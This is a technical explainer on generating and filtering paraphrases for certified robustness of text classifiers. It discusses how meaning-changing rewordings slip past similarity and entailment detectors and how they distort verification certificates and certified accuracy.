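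Two studies from 2026 found a similar pattern in other kinds of writing. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a model continued texts from an opening. At temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9, its continuations were closest in meaning to those written by people. At 1.2, its vocabulary was more varied than theirs, but its content drifted further from theirs. Giving the model a few example texts instead of an opening also increased both variety and drift.

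*A Semiotics-Aware Framework for Evaluating Fidelity and Coverage in Natural Language Generation* (2026) scored several open models on the fidelity of their texts and on how much of the range of human-written text they covered. Most balanced the two best at temperatures below 1. Tiny-Aya had the highest average fidelity and the lowest coverage, as one would expect from a conservative generator.

These results suggest that raising a very low temperature may add variety with little loss of fidelity, but neither of the 2026 studies tested paraphrasing. Low temperatures are not always safer, since greedy decoding made Belem and colleagues' models overstate certainty more often. Newer and stronger models have probably improved the trade-off further, but some sentences have only a few faithful rewordings, and no model can produce more.

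### Clean sets and wide sets

For a perturbation set, diversity matters because it determines coverage, the share of genuine rewordings that the set contains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users might word a request in 100 equally faithful ways, and that a developer asks two generators for 20 rewordings each:

- The cautious generator changes the correct label in 1% of its outputs. Most of the others are near-copies, and only 4 match wordings that users might choose, so coverage is 4%. The chance that the set contains at least one label-changing member is 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.
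- The adventurous generator changes the label in 10% of its outputs. The other 18 all match different wordings that users might choose, so coverage is 18%. The chance of at least one label-changing member is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

Average fidelity makes the adventurous generator look fairly safe, since 90% of its outputs keep the label. But a certificate requires the same answer on every member, so a single label-changing member matters however many faithful ones surround it. (A wider set is also harder to verify, which is a separate trade-off.)

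Asking for more rewordings doesn't solve the problem. With 100 outputs, the cautious generator's chance of including at least one that changes the label rises to 63%, while coverage may hardly improve if the new outputs repeat the old ones. Coverage depends on how much the outputs differ from each other. Twenty outputs that share one new wording may be far from the source, but they cover only one more way of making the request.

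Requiring a fixed number of paraphrases per source sentence adds to the risk of changing the meaning. A generator may be able to produce only two faithful versions of a sentence full of names and doses. If it must produce five, it has to repeat itself or change something that matters. A developer can avoid this by letting the number vary with the sentence. Using a generator that produces more varied paraphrases and discarding its errors could provide higher coverage, provided the developer can find the errors.

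## How changes of meaning are detected, and how many slip through

A detector compares a source with a rewording and decides whether to keep the rewording. Measuring its errors takes two figures. The catch rate is the share of meaning-changing rewordings it rejects, and the false-rejection rate is the share of faithful paraphrases it rejects. The detectors that need the least computation compare only words, and stricter ones compare what the two texts imply. Some of the most widely used detectors often give a rewording that reverses the meaning a better score than a faithful paraphrase.

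### Word overlap

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two texts. It is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. The table shows the index for rewordings of "The patient took two tablets on Monday and did not vomit", ignoring capitals. The last column gives the cosine similarity of the word counts, explained below.

| Output | Meaning | Jaccard index | Cosine of word counts |
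|---|---|---|---|
| The patient took two tablets on Monday and did vomit. | reversed | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| The patient took three tablets on Monday and did not vomit. | altered | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| The patient took two tablets on Monday and vomited. | reversed | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| The patient took two tablets on Monday. | omission | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| On Monday the patient took two tablets and had no vomiting. | kept | 0.57 | 0.73 |

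The only faithful paraphrase has the lowest score, so any threshold that rejects a faulty paraphrase would also reject the faithful one.

This pattern is common because people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but may replace nearly every word when they restate it. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured this on short instructions. Typical reversals had a Jaccard index of about 0.72 with the original, compared with about 0.06 for complete rewordings that kept the meaning.

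### Cosine similarity

With an embedding E, the cosine similarity of a source x and an output x′ is

cos(x, x′) = E(x) · E(x′) / (‖E(x)‖ ‖E(x′)‖)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The simplest embedding just counts words, with one dimension per word. The source about the patient has eleven different words, so dropping "not" leaves ten shared words and a cosine of

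10 / √(11 × 10) ≈ 0.95

If a sentence has n different words, dropping one gives a bag-of-words cosine similarity of √((n − 1)/n) with the original, which is about 0.99 for 50 words. Dropping "not" therefore lowers the similarity less in a longer sentence.

Modern encoders often give "not" too little weight, although they take word order and context into account and could in principle give it more. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about a grant programme that differ only in whether funding "may" or "may very well" be available. Their cosine similarity with the encoder SONAR is 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raises it to 0.98.

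Cao (2025) tested the problem more systematically in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*. In one example, people had rated "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost equivalent to "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Eight of nine encoders gave the negated original a higher similarity score than this paraphrase, and the ninth gave both the same score. This example is worse than average, though. Among pairs that people had rated as very similar, the paraphrase scored higher than the negation in 77% of cases. Among pairs rated roughly similar, the split was close to even.

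One explanation is that developers often train encoders on questions paired with answers. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023) points out that a sentence and its negation can both be valid answers to the same question. For example, either version of the report could answer "Did the patient vomit?" An encoder that places answers near their questions will therefore place the two versions near each other, which is useful for search but makes the change of meaning harder to detect.

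Medical text has the same problem. In a small test, *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021) found that every model gave negated sentences and sentences with an antonym higher similarity scores, on average, than pairs that experts considered highly similar.

Researchers still use cosine scores as evidence that a paraphrase kept its meaning. In *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, Moore and Shah (2025) had two LLMs turn formal mathematical statements into English and compared the results with reference wordings. The cosines were mostly between 0.62 and 0.78, and they concluded that the meaning was largely preserved. They then attributed later differences in performance mainly to wording. However, a paraphrase that leaves out a condition could score in the same range as a faithful one.

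### An audit of a cosine filter

Frias tested a working filter that checks whether a rewritten instruction keeps its original meaning. The filter flags a rewrite when its cosine similarity to the original falls below 0.60, a threshold that developers have also used to filter LLM rewordings for a verified classifier. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning and 15 that kept it.

The filter accepted all 71 faulty rewrites. One changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness, and scored 0.96. Even the lowest score, 0.83, was high enough to pass.

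A higher threshold would not have helped much. Even when Frias chose the threshold using the test data, the filter's balanced accuracy was at most 0.58. Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the share of faithful rewrites accepted, so guessing scores 0.5.

Frias also measured how often a faithful rewrite outscored a faulty one, which would happen half the time by chance. The figure was 43–44% for negations and lower for two other kinds of error. When the rewrite weakened an obligation, as in "must" to "should", it was 0% in one collection of texts and 12.5% in the other. For changed quantities or units, it was 16% and 7%. These errors change very little of the sentence.

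The collections were small, and one researcher generated the texts with one model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other filters. Some encoders did better in a fairer comparison, where Frias matched reversals with paraphrases that shared just as many words with the source. The best two scored the paraphrase higher in 79–90% of comparisons. Their embeddings do contain information about negation, but in ordinary text the effect of word overlap is large enough to hide it. The best threshold typically shifted by about 0.26 between pairs with many shared words and pairs with few.

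Better encoders may be possible. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) retrains them on examples of negation and hedging written by an LLM. Without changing the encoder, Cao gives more weight to the dimensions that best separate negations from paraphrases, but only for tasks where negation matters, since the same weighting could make topic search worse. Any such repair needs testing on text by other writers, because one of Frias's repairs, which took word overlap into account, had a balanced accuracy of 0.75 on the first collection but 0.53 on texts from a separate writing session.

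### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Developers train it on sentence pairs that people have labelled. To test for mutual entailment, a developer runs the model on the original and the paraphrase in both orders, and accepts the paraphrase only if it passes both times.

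A perfect model would catch every error in the table above. It would also catch changes in certainty, such as "may be" to "is".

Real models make mistakes, and the second run gives them another chance to do so. If a model recognizes entailment 95% of the time and its errors in the two directions are independent, it accepts a faithful paraphrase with probability

0.95² ≈ 0.90

and so rejects about one faithful paraphrase in ten.

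An entailment model's verdict can also depend on wording. Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, reworded one or both sentences in standard entailment examples and checked by hand that the correct answer stayed the same. RoBERTa changed its verdict on 8% of the 1,126 examples, GPT-3 on 10%, and an older recurrent network on 17%. The rates were higher when both sentences were reworded. These models are now dated, but the weakness matters when an entailment model is used to filter paraphrases, because every text it judges is a rewording.

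An entailment model also needs statements as input. Frias reports that one such model scored faithful rewrites of instructions above faulty ones 83% of the time in the first collection, but only 53% of the time in the second (confidence interval 36–71%). One possible reason for the lower figure is that an instruction, like a question, is neither true nor false.

### Questions and answers

In a question-answering check, a program writes questions about the source, such as "Did the patient vomit?" and "How many tablets did the patient take?" A model answers each question from the source and then from the paraphrase. Different answers signal an error.

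Questions written from the source reveal omissions, because the output doesn't contain the answers. They can't reveal additions, such as a rash the source never mentions, because no question will ask about it. To detect additions, the program also has to write questions from the output and look for the answers in the source.

The check can miss anything that no question covers. "What did the patient take?" gets the answer "tablets" from both versions even if the number has changed. The check can also easily miss a change in certainty, since "What does the scan show?" may get the answer "pneumonia" whether pneumonia is confirmed or only suspected. Comparing the answers can also introduce errors, because "two" should match "a pair" but not "two or more". An advantage over a similarity score is that the developer can see what went wrong from the question that failed.

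### Rules for numbers, names and negations

A program can extract specific items from the original and the paraphrase and require them to match. In the text about the patient, it might compare the number of tablets, the day and the negated symptoms. Hospital notes contain so many negated findings that researchers published a program for recognizing them, NegEx, in 2001.

Simple rules miss swapped numbers and moved negations, and they can also reject faithful paraphrases. For example, a rule that requires the same negative words in both texts would reject "did not vomit" as a paraphrase of "had no vomiting".

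More elaborate programs avoid some of these errors by first parsing the text into a structure. The scoring program that Laban and colleagues wrote for recipes in DELEGATE-52 extracts the ingredients with their quantities and units. It ignores their order and treats 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter as equal, but gives a much lower score if 200 g becomes 800 g.

The drawback is that someone has to write and test a parser for every kind of text, and emails and film reviews lack the predictable structure of recipes and ledgers. A parser can also compare only what it extracts. If it records "pneumonia" but not the "possible" before it, it will not detect a paraphrase that drops "possible".

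### LLM judges

An LLM judge reads both texts and answers a question about them. It needs no parser or fixed list of errors, and the developer can choose any of the three tests of sameness by describing it in the prompt. The judge can also use background knowledge, such as the fact that Fort Lauderdale is in Florida.

This flexibility makes the result depend heavily on the judge and the question it is asked. When two judges checked tweets that Claude had rewritten, one rejected three times as many as the other. A judge that looks for factual errors may accept a change from "may be" to "is", which is why Belem and colleagues used a separate judge for certainty. A judge from the same family as the rewriter could also make the same mistakes, such as reading "if" as "if and only if".

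### SHROOM

*SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) describes SHROOM, a competition that compared many of these methods on the same outputs. Forty-two teams built hallucination detectors for it. The organizers collected 4,000 outputs: 1,500 translations, 1,500 word definitions and 1,000 paraphrases. Five annotators judged each output, and the majority decided the label.

The annotators answered the question "Does the following AI output only contain information supported by the Reference?" This tests only whether the reference entails the output, not whether the output entails the reference. "The patient took two tablets on Monday" would pass despite its omission, because the source supports everything in it. The labels therefore cannot be used to measure how well a detector finds omissions.

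The organizers also deliberately made the paraphrases more likely to change the meaning. For one part of the competition, they had a model write 50 candidates for each sentence from the European Parliament's proceedings and kept the one that shared the least wording with the source. For the other, they used film subtitles and told a model to write outputs up to 1.5 times as long as it normally would, to provoke hallucinations. They then selected the final examples by hand. Even so, annotators agreed on a hallucination less often for paraphrases than for translations or definitions.

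Teams could inspect the model that had produced each output in the model-aware track, but not in the model-agnostic track. The organizers' baseline used a small LLM, Mistral 7B, to judge whether the reference supported the output. The table compares the official results on all three kinds of output with those in *SLPL SHROOM at SemEval2024 Task 06* (Fallah, Gooran and colleagues, 2024), which tested several methods on the trial data.

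| Method | Accuracy, model-agnostic | Accuracy, model-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Always "not a hallucination" | 0.593 | 0.633 |
| Organizers' baseline, Mistral 7B | 0.697 | 0.745 |
| Best team in each track | 0.847 | 0.813 |
| Cosine similarity (Fallah and colleagues) | 0.658 | 0.706 |
| One LLM judge, Zephyr 7B (Fallah and colleagues) | 0.694 | 0.700 |
| Zephyr judging the opinions of two LLMs (Fallah and colleagues) | 0.692 | 0.686 |
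| Entailment from reference to output (Fallah and colleagues) | 0.780 | 0.777 |

The baseline's score of 0.697 is only 0.104 higher than that of a program that never reads the text. In Fallah and colleagues' tests, the entailment model was clearly the best method, although it was much smaller than the LLMs. The judge did no better when given the verdicts of two LLMs, including its own, than it did alone.

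Disagreement between the annotators limits how high a score can go. They split three to two on about 30% of the outputs. A detector that was always right on the other 70% and guessed on these would score

0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85

which is almost exactly the best result. Mickus and colleagues note that the top scores are consistent with this explanation, though it doesn't prove that the winners made no mistakes on clear cases. Teams that submitted more often also tended to rank higher, so luck may have helped some of them.

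Bhamidipati and colleagues tested whether checking entailment in both directions works better for paraphrases. On the validation data, it raised accuracy for all four of their models. For one of them, accuracy rose from 0.728 to 0.752, a difference of three paraphrases out of about 125. The labels also count omissions as acceptable, so every omission that a two-way test correctly finds is scored as an error.

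The same four models reached an accuracy of only 0.21–0.22 on the paraphrases in the model-aware track. Reversing every verdict would have given about 0.78, so a systematic fault seems more likely than difficult examples. The set-up may be faulty, or the test may have rejected nearly every paraphrase because the organizers had chosen the least similar ones, many of which could have left something out.

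The generators and detectors in SHROOM are now old, so the competition remains useful mainly for its lessons about labels and baselines.

### Choosing between two paraphrases

Gogoulou and colleagues gave detectors an easier task in 2025. Each example had a source and two paraphrases, and the detector had to pick the one that contained a hallucination. The test set had 119 examples in English and 119 in Swedish. Omissions again didn't count as errors, so "it is cold" was an acceptable paraphrase of "it is cold and wet".

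The table shows F1 scores for several open LLMs, averaged over six English prompts, and for a small entailment model. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Detector | English | Range over prompts | Swedish | Range over prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model (BGE-M3) | 0.90 | none | 0.92 | none |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.86 | 0.69–0.94 | 0.76 | 0.62–0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.81 | 0.76–0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79–0.86 |
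| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.63 | 0.41–0.85 | 0.58 | 0.39–0.77 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.51 | 0.35–0.87 | 0.52 | 0.49–0.58 |

Llama 3 70B beat the entailment model in English with three of the six prompts. No LLM beat the entailment model in Swedish with any prompt, including prompts written in Swedish.

Scores depended heavily on the wording of the question. Llama 3 8B scored 0.35 in English when asked which paraphrase was a hallucination, with no definition of the word, and 0.87 when asked which one supports the source. Mixtral 8x22B also scored best with the second question. Some low scores came from unusable answers rather than wrong ones. The Mixtral models, for instance, sometimes answered that both paraphrases were hallucinations or that neither was.

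These scores would probably fall if the models had to filter outputs one at a time. If an entailment model gives the good paraphrase a probability of 0.3 and the faulty one 0.1, it picks correctly because only the order matters, but a filter that requires at least 0.5 would reject both. The annotators also agreed strongly about which outputs were hallucinations (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.9), so the test contained few of the borderline cases that made SHROOM hard.

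### Generic measures on long documents

By 2026, much stronger judges were available. Laban and colleagues tested one of them, GPT-5.4, on 9,851 documents from DELEGATE-52 that models had edited and restored. They used Spearman's ρ to check how well generic measures reproduced the scores from their parsers. Spearman's ρ compares how two measures rank the same items, and its square is the share of the variance in one ranking that the other explains.

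GPT-5.4 did best, with ρ = 0.634, or about 40% of the variance. But many of the documents were easy to score because most of the text was missing. Among the roughly 4,600 whose length was within 20% of the original's, its ρ fell to 0.474:

0.474² ≈ 0.22

Every generic measure explained less than 25% of the variance on these harder documents. Simple measures of overlap reached a correlation of about 0.40, not far below the LLM's. BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual tokens, reached only 0.284, probably because it processes only the first 512 tokens.

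Overlap scores were often too low for documents whose wording had changed harmlessly. Scores from embeddings and LLM judges were often too high for documents that looked right but contained serious errors, which is the more dangerous mistake for a filter.

The comparison treats the parsers' scores as correct, so some of the disagreement may come from parser errors. Grading the damage to a document of several thousand tokens is also harder than checking whether one sentence kept its "not", and newer models are probably better at both. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a strong LLM can judge long texts reliably.

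### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose that a generator changes the meaning in 5% of its outputs, and that a detector catches 80% of these but also rejects 10% of the faithful ones. Of 1,000 outputs, 50 are bad, and 10 of them get through. Of the 950 good ones, 855 remain. The share of bad outputs after filtering is

10 / (10 + 855) ≈ 1.2%

In general, if b is the share of bad outputs before filtering, c the catch rate and r the false-rejection rate, the share that remains is

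b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − r)]

Filtering lowers the error rate from 5% to 1.2%, but that may not be enough for a set of rewordings. Among 20 unfiltered outputs, the chance of at least one changed meaning is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. Among 20 filtered outputs, it is about 21%. To lower that chance to 1% with the same false-rejection rate, the detector would have to catch about 99.1% of the errors.

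Accuracy is a poor measure of how many changes of meaning a detector catches. Only 5% of this generator's outputs change the meaning, so a detector that accepts every output is 95% accurate but catches none of the changes. The filter in the example catches 40 of the 50 bad outputs and correctly accepts 855 good ones, yet its accuracy is only 89.5%.

An average catch rate also doesn't show which kinds of error get through. Suppose a detector catches every wrong number and missing negation, which together make up four fifths of the bad outputs, but misses every change of certainty, which make up the rest. The catch rate is 80%, but all the remaining errors are changes of certainty, and running the same detector again would remove none of them.

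A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes. Two independent detectors like the one in the example would leave

(50 × 0.2²) / (50 × 0.2² + 950 × 0.9²) ≈ 0.26%

But if the second detector misses exactly the same errors as the first and independently rejects another tenth of the faithful outputs, the share of bad outputs among those accepted rises from 1.2% to 1.3%. Combining an entailment model with a comparison of numbers is therefore better than combining two similar encoders.

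The tenth of faithful outputs that a detector rejects is also not a random sample. A filter based on overlap or cosine similarity tends to remove the most heavily reworded paraphrases, so it reduces the set's coverage as well as its size. An entailment model may reject paraphrases that rely on outside knowledge.

Many developers have the generator try again until the detector accepts an output, so that every source gets its full number of paraphrases. This makes difficult sentences a particular risk. If the generator changes the meaning of one sentence half the time, the same filter leaves

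(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 18%

of the accepted outputs bad.

The only way to know the remaining error rate is to have people check a sample of what the filter accepted. Even if they find no errors, they must check about 316 outputs before the upper limit of the Wilson interval falls to 1.2%. People also miss some changes. Crowdworkers had approved the rewordings in Verma and colleagues' examples as similar in meaning to the originals, but when the researchers rechecked them, the original label was no longer correct for 52 of 1,178, or about 4%.

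## What a certificate proves when its set contains changed meanings

A certificate proves that a classifier f gives the same label y to every text in the perturbation set S(x). If a generator adds a text whose correct label is not y to the set, the proof still holds, but it also shows that f mislabels that text.

### The argument

For the source "The patient took two tablets on Monday and did not vomit", the argument has three steps:

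1. A verifier proves that f gives the label "no adverse reaction" to every member of S(x).
2. S(x) contains "The patient took two tablets on Monday and vomited", whose correct label is "adverse reaction".
3. Therefore f gives this member the wrong label.

The certificate proves that the classifier gets the sentence with "vomited" wrong, so a tester who finds that sentence doesn't need to run the classifier on it to find the mistake.

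Developers usually draw the opposite conclusion, that f is right about every member. This requires assuming that every member has the same correct label as the source, which Jia and colleagues made part of their definition. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, separate two conditions for robustness. The classifier must give every nearby input the label of x, and it must classify every nearby input correctly. Evaluations check only the first condition, because the correct labels of the nearby inputs are often unknown. If S(x) contains the sentence with "vomited", no classifier can meet both conditions.

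A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false of the set it was given. This verifier meets that standard here, because the property is true of the set. The specification is invalid, however, because the set contains a text that doesn't belong there. A region can therefore be formally verified and still contain sentences of the wrong class, and a better verifier would not prevent this. Casadio and colleagues warn that specifications are more likely to be wrong for text than in many other areas of verification, since they depend on the models that generate and embed the sentences.

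### Which claims survive

If f gives every text in a set the same label, it also gives that label to every text in any subset. The guarantee therefore still holds for the genuine rewordings in S(x), whatever else is in the set. In the table, a genuine rewording keeps both the meaning and the correct label of x.

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| f gives every member of S(x) the same label | true | The verifier proved it |
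| f gives the same label to all genuine rewordings in S(x) | true | They are a subset of S(x) |
| f labels the genuine rewordings in S(x) correctly | true if y is correct for x | They share the correct label of x |
| f labels every member of S(x) correctly | false | It mislabels the sentence with "vomited" |
| f labels all genuine rewordings of x correctly | unproved | S(x) may leave some out |

Missing rewordings are a separate problem. If S(x) leaves out "On Monday the patient took two tablets and had no vomiting", f might wrongly flag that sentence, and the certificate would still be true but would cover less than its users may think.

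The two problems also need different repairs. Adding a missing rewording requires a new proof unless the old one already covers it, but removing a label-changing member doesn't, because the old proof still covers the rest of the set. A developer who has a certificate can have people check the set and delete the label-changing members. If they find them all, the claim that f labels every member correctly becomes true without another run of the verifier. If certification failed, the developer has to run the verifier again after the deletions, since the deleted members may have caused the failure.

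### The chance of at least one bad member

Let p be the chance that an output of the generator changes the correct label. If the outputs are independent, the chance that a set of n outputs contains at least one label-changing member is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The value of p is usually lower than the meaning-change rate. If a generator changes the meaning in 8% of its outputs, and a quarter of those changes affect the label, p is 2%. The chance of at least one bad member is then 28% for a set of 16 and 87% for a set of 100. Keeping that chance below 5% would require p to be below about 0.3% for 16 members and 0.05% for 100.

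In practice, outputs for the same source are not independent, because some sentences are harder to reword than others. Suppose that the generator changes the label in 20% of its outputs for one source in ten, and never for the rest. The average is still 2%, but the share of sets of 16 with a bad member is now

0.1 × (1 − 0.8¹⁶) ≈ 9.7%

Even with 100 members per set, only about 10% of sets are affected, since nine in ten sources carry no risk. Differences in difficulty between sources always lower the share of affected sets, because they concentrate the errors in fewer sets.

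If each of a set's n members has a probability p of being wrong, the chance that the set contains at least one error is between p and np, however the errors are related. For 16 members at p = 2%, the chance is 2% if all the outputs for a source are always wrong together, and 32% if no set ever contains more than one error. A prompt that asks for several different rewordings at once could push the chance toward the upper limit by making the model avoid repeating itself.

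An average error rate is therefore not enough to tell how many certificates are affected. To find out directly, people can check every member of the sets for a random sample of sources.

### What one outlier does to a box

The sets that Casadio and colleagues verify are boxes in the embedding space. In each dimension, the box runs from the smallest coordinate of any variant to the largest, so a single outlier can enlarge it considerably. Suppose the source has the embedding (0, 0) and a faithful rewording has (1, 1). The box around them is a square of area 1. If the generator adds a text at (5, 4), the box becomes 5 by 4 and its area 20.

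Real embeddings have more dimensions. Some of the networks in the study take 30 numbers as input, so an outlier that doubled the width of the box in every dimension would multiply its volume by 2³⁰, or about a billion.

A larger box is harder to verify and can contain more unseen sentences with a different correct label. A successful proof guarantees that f misclassifies all of those sentences. The formula for at least one bad member omits them because it counts only the generated texts.

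Rotating the box can help. In the example, a box laid along the line from (0, 0) to (5, 4) encloses all three points with an area of about 1, though it still extends to the outlier.

Casadio and colleagues also describe a way to shrink a box that contains a known sentence of the wrong class. Their program moves one side of the box inward just far enough to exclude the sentence, choosing the side that loses the fewest wanted sentences. If the text at (5, 4) were of the wrong class, this would leave almost the whole area of 20, whereas deleting the text before drawing the box would bring the area back to 1. They note that variants of the unwanted sentence may remain inside the smaller box, and that a network that classifies those variants correctly can then never pass.

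A distant point may still be a good paraphrase, and a sentence that has only lost its "not" may lie so close to the source that it barely enlarges the box. Removing outliers makes the box easier to verify, but it may leave a sentence with the opposite meaning inside.

### Certified accuracy can rank the wrong classifier first

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that the label stays the same across S(x). Members of S(x) whose correct label differs from that of x distort this measure, because a classifier that labels them correctly fails certification.

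Suppose a test has 1,000 source sentences, and 280 of their sets contain at least one member whose correct label differs from its source's. The formula gives about this share, 28%, for sets of 16 members at p = 2%. Two classifiers label every source correctly. The first also labels every member of every set correctly, while the second gives each member the label of its source.

| | Careful classifier | Rigid classifier |
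|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 72% | 100% |
| Sets in which it labels every member correctly | 100% | 72% |

A developer who chose between the two classifiers by certified accuracy would pick the rigid one. Real classifiers lie between these two, so the distortion would normally be smaller.

The extreme case is a classifier that gives every input the same label. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, point out that no change to an input can alter such a classifier's answer. It therefore misses every change in the correct label. If 90% of medical reports describe no adverse reaction, a classifier that never flags anything has a certified accuracy of 90%.

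Zhang and Sun measured the overstatement for image classifiers. They sampled points near each test image and checked whether the classifier also labelled those points correctly. Counting these errors lowered the certified accuracy from 60.1% to 54.3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and from 73.8% to 41.7% on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

### Training a classifier to ignore changes

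Ordinary networks often fail verification, so developers first train them to be stable on the perturbation sets. If S(x) contains the sentence with "vomited", developers are then training the network on that sentence as an example of "no adverse reaction".

Ordinary training averages the loss over all examples, so a classifier can often tolerate a few wrong labels. But some training methods for certification minimize the worst loss in each set. If a classifier interprets "vomited" correctly, the highest loss in this set comes from the paraphrase whose meaning changed, because its label is wrong. Training then concentrates on changing the classifier's correct answer for that paraphrase.

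Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested whether training for stability makes classifiers miss real changes of meaning. They trained the language models BERT and RoBERTa with SAFER, which randomly replaces words with synonyms. They then attacked the models with synonyms and with antonyms. The synonym attack succeeds if the model changes its answer when the correct label stays the same. The antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the model keeps its old answer.

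The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, and on pairs of Quora questions that may be duplicates.

| Model and task | Synonym attack, ordinary training | Synonym attack, SAFER | Antonym attack, ordinary training | Antonym attack, SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 37% | 11% | 57% | 63% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 31% | 10% | 56% | 67% |
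| BERT, Quora | 21% | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| RoBERTa, Quora | 19% | 5% | 41% | 46% |

In every row, SAFER made the model more stable under synonyms but more likely to miss an antonym. One antonym attack changed a question about the difference between analog and digital systems into a question about their "sameness", and a BERT model still classified it as a duplicate of the paired question, which asked about their difference.

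Part of the effect may come from the synonym sets. Chen and colleagues built them from each word's nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors, where antonyms can also be close together, so replacing a word with one of its "synonyms" may sometimes have changed the correct label.

When Chen and colleagues added or removed a negation instead of using an antonym, training for stability made the models worse on the Quora questions but had no significant effect on MNLI. So synonym training alone doesn't always make a model ignore negation. Training on a set that contains reversed sentences should have a stronger effect, since the model then learns the wrong answer directly, but Chen and colleagues did not test such sets.

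Their remedy adds a second term to the training loss:

max(0, d(x, x_syn) + m − d(x, x_ant))

Here d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, x_syn is a variant with synonyms, x_ant is a variant with an antonym, and m is a margin. The term is zero only if the antonym variant is farther from the source than the synonym variant by at least m. With this loss, RoBERTa's failure rates on MNLI were 33% for antonyms and 28% for synonyms. Both are lower than with ordinary training, but the model lost most of the stability under synonyms that SAFER had given it. The method also requires developers to know which variants change the label, and they don't know this for unchecked output from a paraphrase generator.

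### The precedent in images

Researchers had already found this problem in image classifiers. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that neural networks are too sensitive to irrelevant changes and not sensitive enough to relevant ones. The second fault is called excessive invariance.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found that the formal certificate of a handwritten-digit classifier covered images that had changed into a different digit. The classifier's developers had proved that it was at least 87% accurate on the test images, even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The proof assumed that such changes never turn one digit into another.

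Tramèr and colleagues looked for alterations within the limit that changed which digit people saw. For each of 100 test images, a program found a similar image of a different digit and altered the test image's pixels to look more like it. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an image counted as changed if at least 70% of its raters agreed on a new digit. By this measure, 37% of the automatically altered images and 88% of those altered by hand had changed.

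The certified classifier gave 96% of the automatically altered images their original label, roughly as the proof implied. But it agreed with the human labels on only 63% of them, and on 12% of the images altered by hand. It therefore disagreed with people about as often as the alterations had changed the digit. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the proof is mathematically correct but does not deliver 87% robust accuracy. They deliberately searched for damaging images, so the 12% doesn't describe typical altered images, but a certificate covers every image within the limit, including the damaging ones.

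They trace the problem to the way the set is defined. A distance is aligned with the correct labels if every input is closer to all the inputs that share its label than to any input with a different label. If the distance is misaligned, a limit low enough to exclude every label-changing input may also exclude harmless variants, and a higher limit may let in both.

Text has the same difficulty. Measured by word overlap, the sentence with "did vomit", which reverses the meaning, is closer to the source than the faithful sentence with "had no vomiting".

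Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. With such a distance and one correctly labelled example of each class, anyone could classify a new input correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. The proof does not rule out useful perturbation sets. A short list of rewordings that people have checked can be free of errors without any general measure of distance, but it will leave out many other rewordings that keep the meaning.

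### Texts without a clear label

So far, every text has had one correct label. If informed people disagree about a text, no classifier can agree with all of them. The Bayes error is the lowest average error that any classifier could achieve on such data:

β = E[1 − max_k P(k | x)]

P(k | x) is the probability that x has the label k, and E is the average over all inputs. For example, if four in five experts would label a report as an adverse reaction, that report contributes 0.2 to the average, even for the best possible classifier.

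Zhang and Sun show that the limit is stricter for robustness, because an input counts as a success only if f cannot be wrong about it or any of its neighbours. An input with an uncertain label fails this test whatever f answers. With K classes, the share of inputs that fail is at least

K / (K − 1) · β

With two classes, the share of inputs that are ambiguous is at least twice the Bayes error, because the best classifier is wrong about an ambiguous input at most half the time. A Bayes error of 5% therefore means that at least 10% of inputs are ambiguous.

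Certificates can also conflict when every label is clear. Suppose a test contains both the report with "did not vomit" and the report with "vomited", and the first report's perturbation set includes the second. A certificate for the first requires f to leave the second unflagged, but a certificate for the second requires f to flag it. No classifier can satisfy both requirements, so including the second report in the first's set limits the certified accuracy that any method could reach on this test.

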